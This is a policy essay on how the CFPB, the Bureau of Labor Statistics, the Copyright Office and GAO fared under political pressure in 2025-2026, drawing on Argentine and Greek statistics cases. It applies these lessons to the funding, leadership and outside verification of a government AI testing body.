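The director also decides how much money the bureau gets. Every quarter the Federal Reserve's Board "shall transfer" the sum that the director considers "reasonably necessary". *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, centered on this passage. The act capped the yearly total at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $823 million in fiscal 2025. Congress's appropriations committees may not review the transfers, and the director doesn't need the consent of the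 Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that vets other agencies' spending. A director who needs more than the cap allows must report the shortfall and ask Congress for an ordinary appropriation.

The bureau's independent funding and its removal clause each covered a gap in the other. Without its own income, a hostile congressional committee could have cut the bureau's budget and left a director who was protected from dismissal with no staff to do the work. The removal clause kept a President from replacing a director for using the money to sue a bank the President favored. Members of Congress later told a court, in a brief written for them by the Constitutional Accountability Center, that funding outside the yearly budget process was "absolutely essential" to the bureau's independence.

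The drafters were guarding against outsiders who wanted to underfund the bureau. They left the amount of funding to the director's judgment, apparently because they expected every director to want the money.

### The Supreme Court strikes down one protection and upholds the other

Seila Law, a California firm that offered debt-relief services, refused the bureau's demand for documents, arguing that the removal clause unconstitutionally protected the bureau's director from being removed by the President. In 2020, ten years after the clause became law, the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four but left the rest of the bureau intact.

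In that case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the bureau's independent funding made the threat to presidential control worse, because a President can normally influence an agency through its budget. Congress had combined this funding with protection from removal to make the bureau stronger, but the combination helped persuade the Court to strike down the removal protection.

Presidents of both parties then used the power the ruling gave them. President Biden requested and received the resignation of Kathleen Kraninger, a Trump appointee, on the day he took office in 2021. President Trump dismissed Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025, about 20 months before Chopra's term ended.

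The funding survived a separate challenge. Trade groups for payday lenders objected to a rule limiting how often lenders can try to withdraw money from a borrower's empty account. They argued that the rule was void because the Constitution allows public money to be spent only under "Appropriations made by Law", and Congress had never voted on the bureau's budget. An appeals court agreed with them in 2022.

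On 16 May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association*. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a stated source for stated purposes. He added that it does not have to be annual, and that the earliest Congresses had let customs officers and the post office cover their costs from the money they collected. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, writing that the ruling showed Congress how to give an agency money permanently and lose control of it.

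After 2024, then, the bureau had a secure right to money and a director whom the President could replace on any day.

### An acting director who asked for nothing

On 7 February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought the bureau's acting director. Vought already headed OMB, which the act had deliberately kept away from the bureau's finances. Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who heard the main lawsuit, said that this part of the act now offered the agency "little independence".

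The next day Vought wrote to the Federal Reserve requesting $0 for the coming quarter, saying the bureau could operate on its reserves. Two days after that, employees were ordered by email to "stand down from performing any work task". The employees' union and several consumer groups had already sued, and on 28 March Jackson ordered the government to keep the bureau running.

On 11 April an appeals court relaxed Jackson's order, allowing the bureau to lay off people whose work it had individually judged unnecessary. Less than a week later the bureau tried to dismiss nearly 90 percent of its employees, which would have left about 200 out of 1,700. Jackson halted the layoffs, and on 28 April the appeals court restored the full ban.

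In July, Congress lowered the funding cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a budget law that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. The change limited the bureau to roughly $446 million a year. In October, with the reserves running down, Vought said in an interview that he would close the agency within two or three months.

Vought held the job for almost 18 months without Senate confirmation. Federal law usually limits an acting official to 210 days, but lets the official stay while a nomination is pending and for another 210 days if the Senate returns it. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official who worked on energy and natural resources. The Senate returned the nomination on 3 January 2026, which let Vought stay until 1 August. Many observers thought the nomination was meant to extend Vought's tenure, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach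 nomination to be CFPB director back to president* (2026).

A multi-member board would have made it harder for a President to install a temporary head who refused the bureau's budget. The law on acting officials does not let a President install temporary members on most independent boards, and a single member cannot refuse a budget on behalf of the whole board.

### The dispute over "combined earnings"

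Under the act, the bureau's money comes from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve pays banks interest on their deposits, and after it raised rates to fight inflation in 2022, it began paying out more than it took in. It kept funding the bureau, and its chair, Jerome Powell, testified in February 2025 that the law required it to.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in a memo requested by Vought that "earnings" means profits. On that reading, a Federal Reserve running at a loss had nothing to transfer, and the director had no duty to request money. Vought told the court that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026. He also reported a shortfall to the President and Congress, which would have had to pass a new law to cover it.

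In her ruling of 30 December, Jackson found several problems with the government's reading of "earnings" as profit, although investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Nasdaq use the word that way and Dodd-Frank is a financial statute. The memo subtracted the Federal Reserve's interest payments but not its other costs, a definition that no dictionary or accounting rule supports. When Congress meant profit elsewhere in banking law, it wrote "net earnings". The Federal Reserve does not track the figure the memo relied on, so nobody could have planned a budget around it. The central bank would also risk defunding the bureau whenever it raised interest rates sharply.

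Jackson also noted that the Federal Reserve, which was supposedly unable to pay, had not sought an opinion. The memo did not conclude that the law forbade the bureau to request money. She called the theory a "transparent attempt" to starve the bureau of funds and held that her earlier order required Vought to request them. He did so on 9 January 2026, and the Federal Reserve paid.

The government then argued that the dispute was over, partly because the Federal Reserve seemed to be making a profit again. The evidence was that the accumulated losses recorded on the Federal Reserve's balance sheet had shrunk from $243.82 billion to $243.70 billion. On the government's theory, this change of about 0.05 percent could decide whether the Bureau stayed open.

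In *Rise Economy v. Vought* (2026), decided on 13 March, a second judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, refused to drop the matter because the government still claimed the right to stop requesting funds whenever it decided the Federal Reserve was unprofitable. Opponents might have had to file a new lawsuit every three months. The court held that the director must request funds and may not decide alone whether the Federal Reserve can afford them, according to Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026). The order permanently bars the bureau from relying on the memo, as Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains.

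The plaintiffs in that case, three nonprofit groups, could sue because their work relied on information from the bureau. One statute requires it to support the release of mortgage-lending data, and another requires it to report on consumer complaints, so losing this information was an injury that a court could recognize. By the same reasoning, if the law required an AI testing body to publish evaluations, researchers who relied on them might be able to sue a government that tried to cut off its funding, whereas nobody has an obvious right to CAISI's reports.

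### Where the bureau stood in late 2026

A third judge, in Oregon, ruled against the government on 25 September 2026 in a suit by state attorneys general. The judge found the refusal to request money unconstitutional as well as unlawful, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). The government had already suspended the policy by then, according to Law360 (*Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

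The bureau is receiving its funding, but the President's appointees still run it. The D.C. Circuit returned the layoff case to Jackson on 19 June 2026 and refused to let the government carry out a new plan in the meantime. The plan would have cut about two-thirds of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), or around half of those remaining, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. Both figures could be right if Reuters counted from the bureau's size before staff began to leave. In May the bureau announced that all staff would have to move to its Washington headquarters, which was likely to make more of them resign.

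In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that suspends the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director when Vought's time in that role ran out. On 17 September the Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as director on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). If the full Senate confirms him, the freeze on layoffs would end and a director chosen by the President would control the budget.

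That director would have a good deal of discretion even if every ruling stands. A judge can order a director to ask for money, but the statute lets the director determine how much is reasonably necessary, so one who wants a small bureau can ask for a small sum every quarter. In November 2025 Vought put the bureau's needs for fiscal 2026 at $279.6 million. In a footnote to the same letter, he estimated that complying with Jackson's order would take $677.5 million, and he did not explain the difference.

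The bureau's separate income probably saved it from closing in early 2026. The words "shall transfer" gave three judges a clear duty to enforce, and the Federal Reserve has never refused a request. But the income could not ensure that the bureau did its job. Many employees spent months on forced leave, and Banking Dive reports that Warren, now a senator, accused Vought at a hearing of dropping cases against companies that had donated to Trump.

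### The power of the purse

Critics of the bureau's funding have a serious argument, because the annual budget vote is Congress's strongest tool for controlling an agency between elections. Either chamber can refuse to fund something, and an official who needs the money must justify the request. The bureau's directors could skip this process, so a Congress that disliked the bureau's rules had to pass a new law, which the President could veto. Republicans tried for more than a decade to change the bureau's funding, but could change the cap only when they held the House, the Senate and the White House at once. The funding also has a cost to taxpayers, since in years when the Federal Reserve makes a profit, any money the bureau draws reduces what the Fed sends to the Treasury.

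While running the bureau, Vought told the Senate that it "remains structurally defective", and in July 2026 he urged House members to restrict its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

Defenders can reply that Congress did use its power of the purse. It chose the source of the money, set a limit in 2010 and nearly halved that limit in 2025. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee now want to restore the old funding and lock it in, according to *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026).

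The events of 2025 suggest a different criticism, that the President could easily cut off funding Congress had placed outside its own yearly control. Once the President could replace the director at will, the White House controlled the bureau's income. A 1974 law requires a President who wants to withhold money appropriated for an ordinary agency to notify Congress, but Vought could leave the bureau's money at the Federal Reserve just by not requesting it.

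### Fees, multi-year money and an AI tester

Few public bodies have income like the Federal Reserve's to share, so an AI evaluation body would probably need another source of funding. It could charge the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, relied on such fees, and Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue in the years before that bank failed in 2008. Institutions could also change regulators by changing their charters, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the thrift office in 2007. The Dodd-Frank Act later abolished the office. Fees would grow with the industry, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so each would pay a large share of the evaluation body's budget and could threaten to stop cooperating.

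Congress can also appropriate money for several years at once. In 2022 it gave the Commerce Department $50 billion for the semiconductor industry in installments over five years, including some for research at NIST. The department could plan factories and laboratories without waiting for each year's budget. The money was less safe from the executive branch, and in August 2025 the administration used $5.7 billion in unpaid Intel grants to pay for part of a government stake in the company.

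Multi-year funding suits an evaluation body better than fees or a fixed cap. The body's main costs are computing power and specialist pay, and cloud providers charge much less for capacity reserved for one to three years. A specialist who gives up a company salary will also want some assurance that the job will exist in three years, although multi-year funding would not lift CAISI's cap on expert hires.

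A cap that rises only with inflation, like the bureau's, would work badly for a body that tests AI systems. Suppose the body has $20 million a year and spends half of it on computing. If its computing bill grows by 30 percent a year and its budget by 3 percent, computing alone will cost more than the whole budget in the fourth year. Congress could instead schedule larger installments in later years, let the body carry over unspent money, and vote on the total every five years, which would address much of the critics' complaint.

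The law should require each installment to be paid automatically on a fixed date, so that no director has to request it. A hostile director could still leave the money unspent, so the law would also have to list the evaluations the body must carry out and publish. Courts could then enforce that duty, and somebody outside government would have grounds to sue.

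## The Bureau of Labor Statistics: an official dismissed over published numbers

In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures American employment and prices, over figures he disliked. The bureau went on publishing figures of the same kind, whereas the CFPB kept its income through 2025 but did little of its work. The BLS is one of the older American agencies most like an AI evaluation body. It publishes measurements, cannot fine or ban anyone, and belongs to the Labor Department much as CAISI belongs to Commerce.

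### The jobs report of 1 August 2025

The report showed that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and 258,000 fewer in May and June than the bureau had first estimated, according to PBS News' *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*. June's gain alone shrank from 147,000 to 14,000. Hours after the report came out, Trump announced that he was dismissing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom President Biden had nominated. Trump called the report "rigged" to make him look bad but offered no evidence, as Camino Gonzalez (2025) reported in *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*.

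Each month the bureau surveys employers, many of whom answer late, so it publishes an early estimate and revises it in the next two reports. Once a year it checks the survey against the tax records that nearly all employers file. The May and June revisions were unusually large, and it was fair to ask whether the survey still worked well.

The commissioner was the wrong person to accuse of rigging the job numbers, though. Former commissioners said that the commissioner neither produces the numbers nor sees them until career staff have finished the report, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said the accusation was like "saying the moon is five miles away".

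Other counts also pointed to weaker job growth. A month before the revision, the payroll company ADP reported that private employers cut 33,000 jobs in June, though ADP's count often differs from the bureau's, so this was only weak evidence. In September 2025 the yearly check against tax records suggested that the survey had overstated job growth in the 12 months to March by about 911,000. The labor secretary criticized the bureau for this error. Its size is a reasonable complaint about the survey, but the bureau's own staff found it through a routine procedure and published it five weeks after their chief was dismissed.

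### A four-year term without protection

A President can remove the commissioner without a qualifying reason, as with members of the National Science Board. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation* gives the commissioner four years in office "unless sooner removed" and lists no causes for removal. This contradicts the Association of Public Data Users, a group for people who rely on government statistics, which objected that the dismissal was unlawful because "disliking the data is not a qualifying reason" to remove a commissioner (APDU, 2025).

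Former commissioners from both parties' administrations protested. Beach and Erica Groshen, who led the bureau under President Obama, co-chair the support group Friends of BLS. In *Removal of BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, the group called on Congress to investigate and pointed out that over 90 percent of senators had supported her confirmation. McEntarfer did not get the job back.

The Senate had more influence over who came next. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Days earlier, Antoni had suggested that the bureau temporarily stop publishing its monthly jobs data, according to GlobalCapital's *Trump's job stats takeover threatens market function*. Some Republican senators opposed Antoni, and Trump withdrew the nomination. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015 and was on loan to the White House Council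 of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, as Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for the year in between.

The requirement for Senate confirmation did not prevent McEntarfer's dismissal, but it probably kept out a successor who had talked of stopping the reports. CAISI has no such check, because the commerce secretary can appoint its director without Senate approval.

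### Release calendars and the rules around them

Most of the bureau's protection covers its reports and grew out of an earlier attempt at interference. In 1971 President Nixon's labor secretary, James Hodgson, twice described the job figures more cheerfully than the bureau had, and then canceled the bureau's press briefings. Nixon talked on tape of replacing the commissioner with "a political person". According to The American Prospect, a congressional investigation followed and led to a set of rules for releasing economic figures.

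That rulebook is the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3*, which OMB tightened in 1985. Each agency must publish the dates and times of the coming year's releases in advance. It may change a date only in unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. It must announce any planned change to how it calculates a monthly figure at least three reports ahead, so a government cannot quietly switch to a more favorable method after a bad month. Staff must lock up finished copies. The President gets the figures early through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and other officials may not comment publicly until half an hour after the release, down from an hour in 1985.

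Trump broke the limits on early access. On the evening of 8 January 2026 he posted a chart containing job figures due out the next morning. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026). A White House official called the disclosure "inadvertent" in CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. A former bureau employee told The American Prospect that the acting commissioner then threatened to end the White House's early access, and that the two sides settled on printing an embargo notice on every page. On 20 February Trump commented on disappointing growth figures half an hour before their release. The law provides for fines and jail for early disclosure, but nobody expects a President to face either.

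BLS's release calendar and methods held up better. In July 2026 a project of the American Statistical Association reported that the statistical agencies had largely kept to their release schedules (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, *2026 Midyear Update*). The main gap at BLS came from the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, when staff could not collect the survey behind the unemployment rate. The bureau published no rate for October, the first time it had missed a month. Everyone could see that the figure was missing and knew why. CAISI's reports had no release schedule, so when officials halted them, no report was visibly late.

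### Did the numbers change?

Nobody has found evidence that anyone manipulated the data after the dismissal, and the bureau has kept publishing bad news. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, it issued the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Its figures for 2026 show that employers cut 156,000 jobs in February and 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The November report also lowered the September and October estimates by a combined 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

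This is good evidence against crude falsification, since a President who dismissed one commissioner over weak numbers would be unlikely to order more of them. It is weaker evidence against subtler pressure. The Cato Institute's *Firing Chief Statistician* points out that a successor who fears dismissal can please a President through a report's format and emphasis without changing any figures.

The figures survived largely because of career staff. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, and Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to methods. But the bureau has about 20 percent fewer employees than in 2024, and 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant in July 2026. It has cut the sample of prices behind its inflation index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. The administration also disbanded the outside committees that advised the bureau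 on methods.

Those who remain may become easier to dismiss. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, makes civil servants who influence policy removable at will. The government's personnel office generally rejected requests to exempt statisticians, according to AERA's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government*. The June 2026 order that placed about 8,000 people in the category did not name the bureau, though it covered some statisticians at OMB.

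OMB is the weak point in the arrangement because it wrote Directive 3 and may grant exceptions to it. The chief statistician, who coordinates the federal statistical agencies, works there. In January 2026 the post went to Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official whom Trump had nominated to run the CFPB (Daily Research News, *U.S. Chief Statistician Role Changes Hands Again*, 2026).

A regulation that took effect in December 2024 requires departments to let their statistical agencies choose their own methods. Each department's inspector general must check that it complies, but the first checks are due no earlier than 10 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has ordered two of its statistical agencies to stop using certain techniques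 for protecting the privacy of people in their data. Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines the regulation.

The bureau also has powerful users. Mike Konczal, a former Biden economic adviser, told The American Prospect that hedge funds would call the White House if anyone politicized its data. The government has ended surveys whose users have less influence, such as its annual report on household hunger. The dismissal may also have been expensive. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) measures the rise in economic policy uncertainty after it and estimates that trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the bureau's budget. The estimate rests on a single event, which fell on the same day as a weak jobs report and just after a round of new tariffs, and Groshen is not a neutral party. Still, investors plainly care about the jobs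 report. An AI testing body does not yet have influential users like these, and the companies with the most money at stake in its reports may prefer that they not be published.

### Argentina: a second measurement from outside

In Argentina, political interference also changed the staff and methods behind the official numbers. Early in 2007 the government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. Official inflation then fell well below the rate that shoppers and private economists observed.

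Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist then studying at Harvard, measured the gap independently of INDEC. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software copied prices every day from the website of a large supermarket in each of five countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. He used them to build a price index for each country. The online index roughly matched official inflation everywhere except Argentina, where it showed prices rising by about 20 percent a year while the government reported about 8 percent. Over three and a half years, prices rise by almost 90 percent at the higher rate, compared with about 30 percent at the lower one.

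The comparison with the other countries largely answers the reasonable objection that an index built from a supermarket's website leaves out rent, transport and much else. If online prices were a poor guide to inflation, they should have misled Cavallo in Brazil and Chile as well.

The false figures continued for years after they were exposed. In 2011 the government fined private consultants for publishing their own inflation estimates, and opposition legislators, who had parliamentary immunity, began announcing the average of those estimates instead. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, and a new official index followed in 2014. For seven years, the outside estimates mainly helped people who wanted accurate figures and had access to sources other than the government.

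### Greece: an honest correction that led to prosecution

Greek governments had understated the public deficit for years before Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, took charge of the new statistical authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he corrected the 2009 deficit to 15.4 percent of national income, up from an April estimate of 13.6 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the figure without reservations.

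A former member of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity, and prosecutors opened a criminal case. Judges repeatedly dropped the main charge and higher courts revived it, until it collapsed in 2019. But in 2017 a court had convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a board vote, and had given him a suspended two-year sentence. He also lost a slander case brought by the statistics office's former director of national accounts over remarks defending his revision. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing in the breach-of-duty case.

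ELSTAT was legally independent of the finance ministry, and Georgiou served his full five-year term, but he was still taken to court. His conviction depended on who had the authority to release a number. A statute for an AI testing body should state plainly who has that authority, and it should protect staff from personal lawsuits over findings they reach in good faith.

Eurostat's support could not stop the prosecutions, but it protected the figure's credibility. Because Eurostat had examined the Greek accounts, lenders and other governments could rely on it without having to decide whether to trust Georgiou. ADP's count and the tax records helped McEntarfer in a similar way, but less.

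### Repeating a test on an AI model

Outside checks can therefore reveal that a government has tampered with a result, or clear an official whom a government accuses of tampering. They carry over only partly to AI, because Cavallo could read a supermarket's website without permission, while an AI tester needs access to the model.

Any competent laboratory can rerun CAISI's published tests on models that anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek. Outsiders can also test a closed model once a company sells access to it, but the company may update the model without notice or close the accounts of people who probe it for dangerous abilities. Outsiders have no access before release, when a suppressed finding would matter most.

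Even with access, a mismatch would be harder to interpret than one in inflation figures, because economists broadly agree on what inflation is. How dangerous a model looks depends on how skillfully the testers prompt it and which tools they give it, so two honest teams can reach different answers. Cavallo's design suggests having the second team test many models, including ones in which the government has no interest. If the teams disagree only about a favored company's models, that is suspicious. But with only a handful of leading developers, such a pattern would take a long time to emerge.

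If a tester published its full method, as statisticians do, a developer could train its next model on the test questions. A second body could instead rerun the tests in private, much as Eurostat examined the Greek accounts. The first tester would have to keep its questions and transcripts, and the company would have to preserve the exact version of the model and give the second body access to it. The second body should also answer to a different government or to the legislature, since a minister who controlled both bodies could silence them.

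## The Copyright Office and the Government Accountability Office: bodies attached to Congress

A second testing body could work for Congress, outside the control of the President, who runs the first. Its head would not carry out the law on the President's behalf, so the removal rule in *Trump v. Slaughter* should not apply. Two existing offices show how much protection this arrangement gives in practice. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, and President Trump tried to dismiss its head in May 2025, a day after it released a report on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. The President cannot dismiss its head, but in November 2026 Trump nominated a White House budget official for the job.

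### A report on AI and two dismissals

The President appoints the Librarian of Congress for ten years with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. No statute covers the removal of either official. According to the government's Supreme Court filing, *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (Sauer, 2025), both sides in the later lawsuit therefore agreed that the President may dismiss the Librarian at will and the Librarian may dismiss the Register at will.

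Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The next day the Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of a report on training generative AI, which concluded that some commercial uses of copyrighted works to train models go beyond fair use. AI companies rely in court on this doctrine, which allows some copying without permission. On 10 May the White House personnel office emailed the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, that she had lost her job "effective immediately", SCOTUSblog reported. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche replaced Perlmutter with another Justice Department official.

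Perlmutter alleges that the President removed her because he disagreed with the report. The timing fits, but no court has ruled on the allegation. Trump had also dismissed Hayden before the report came out, which the White House press secretary attributed to Hayden's diversity programs. Perlmutter's dismissal may therefore have been the second step in taking over the Library. The office may even have rushed the report out because Hayden had been dismissed.

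A Librarian could dismiss the Register for any reason, so the motive has limited relevance in court, and Perlmutter's best argument was that Blanche was not the Librarian.

### The fight over the acting Librarian

Trump had relied on the 1998 law on acting officials, which covers executive agencies. Perlmutter argued that the Library is not an executive agency, so Blanche had no authority to remove her. A district judge refused on 28 May and again on 30 July to reinstate her while the case continued, according to Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025). On 10 September 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to reinstate her for that period. Judge Florence Pan compared the dismissal to a President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk.

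The government answered that the Copyright Office does much more than advise Congress. The Register writes regulations, decides applications for copyright registration, seeks fines from owners who fail to deposit copies of their works, and meets foreign governments. The D.C. Circuit itself had called the Library part of the executive branch in earlier cases. Sauer, the solicitor general, added that the Constitution lets "Heads of Departments" appoint lesser officers, so if the Librarian is not a department head, Hayden could not lawfully have appointed Perlmutter.

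*Slaughter* probably strengthened the government's argument about the office's powers, because the Supreme Court in that case treated writing rules and deciding cases as executive work. Reid (2026) agrees in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* but thinks Perlmutter can still win on the narrower question of whether the 1998 law covers the Library. Congress may have left the Library out even if the Library exercises some executive power.

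The Supreme Court avoided both questions. On 30 June 2026, a day after *Slaughter*, it let Perlmutter stay in office in a two-sentence order that it described as "not a ruling on the merits" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). Perlmutter's next brief relied on *Trump v. Cook*, the ruling that kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve (Robertson, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, 2026). The administration replied that the ruling gives her no right to stay in office during the appeal (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). Two senior House Democrats, Morelle and Raskin, supported Perlmutter in September (*Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*, 2026), before the D.C. Circuit had scheduled oral argument.

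Perlmutter, unlike Slaughter, has therefore kept her job for most of the time since her dismissal. But her protection is weak because, as Reid points out, a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate could lawfully dismiss her on the first day. No law ever required past Presidents to leave the Copyright Office alone, and they did so out of political deference.

On 8 June 2026 the House tried to repair part of this by passing H.R. 6028, which would let congressional leaders appoint the Librarian. The same bill would let the President appoint the Register, because supporters consider much of the Copyright Office's work executive (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026). Library and technology groups objected that this could politicize the office's work on AI. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), written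 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar argument. If the Senate agrees to the bill, the President will choose the head of the office that advises Congress on AI and copyright, mainly because that office also registers copyrights. Congress could avoid this for an AI testing body by giving it no regulatory work.

### The Comptroller General and *Bowsher v. Synar*

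GAO comes closer to that model. It has about 3,000 employees, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term. The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a listed cause such as neglect of duty. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never removed anyone this way.

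In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court decided what such an official may do. The year before, Congress had set limits on the federal deficit that would fall to zero by 1991. If the deficit looked likely to exceed the limit, the budget offices of the White House and Congress would estimate the cuts needed in each program. The Comptroller General, then Charles Bowsher, would review their figures and report final ones to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts. This let members of Congress have a neutral accountant make cuts they did not want to vote for one by one.

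Representative Mike Synar, who had opposed the law, sued, and the Court struck down this procedure by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that officials obey whoever can dismiss them, so Congress, which could dismiss the Comptroller General, was in effect using him to carry out its own law. The Constitution leaves that job to the executive. Setting the cuts counted as carrying out the law because the President had to order them.

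The two dissenters had reasonable objections. Justice Byron White thought that a removal power Congress could hardly use without the President's consent was no real threat to the Comptroller General's independence. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the unused 1921 removal clause and kept the deficit law.

Under *Bowsher* and *Slaughter*, the President must generally be able to dismiss an official who enforces the law against companies, and Congress may remove such an official only by impeachment.

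### Auditing a White House that rejects the audits

The Comptroller General can still investigate and report, and that has been enough to cause conflict. The 1974 law on withholding appropriated money requires the Comptroller General to report violations, and GAO has repeatedly accused the Trump administration of breaking that law, according to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026). In September 2026 GAO found that the cancellation of $810 million through a "pocket rescission" was illegal. A President makes a pocket rescission by asking Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires while Congress is still considering the request.

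Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan". The administration also argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to the legislative branch. GAO's place in Congress keeps the President from dismissing its head, but it also gives the President's staff an excuse to ignore its findings.

The 1974 law lets the Comptroller General sue for the release of withheld money. That power became more important in September 2025, when the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because the law probably prevents private groups from suing under another statute to enforce it. But suing to enforce a spending law looks much like executing it, so a court might decide that *Bowsher* bars the Comptroller General from bringing such a suit.

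In 2025 House members also tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to bar it from suing over withheld money without Congress's approval. They failed, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026), and GAO asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 5.9 percent. Its acting head said that GAO would still need to reduce its workforce even with that amount.

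### Choosing the next Comptroller General

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025. He had already named Orice Williams Brown as the acting head, as the law requires (CREW's *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power*). This rule kept Trump from installing a temporary head of GAO, as he had done at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and tried to do at the Library of Congress.

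When the post of GAO head falls vacant, a 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three people to the president. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes how this has worked. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and President Reagan picked one of them, Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the two parties could not agree and sent separate lists. President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists, after the post had been vacant for more than two years. The parties sent separate lists again in 2010, after interviewing some 20 candidates.

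In 2026 the commission did not meet. On a Wednesday afternoon in the week after the midterm elections, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices to submit names by eight the next morning. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had submitted their own lists last time. The parties did submit their own lists in 2010, but after more than a year of work. On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management. GAO had been accusing their office of breaking the law. The law did not require the President to choose from the commission's list, but earlier Presidents had always done so.

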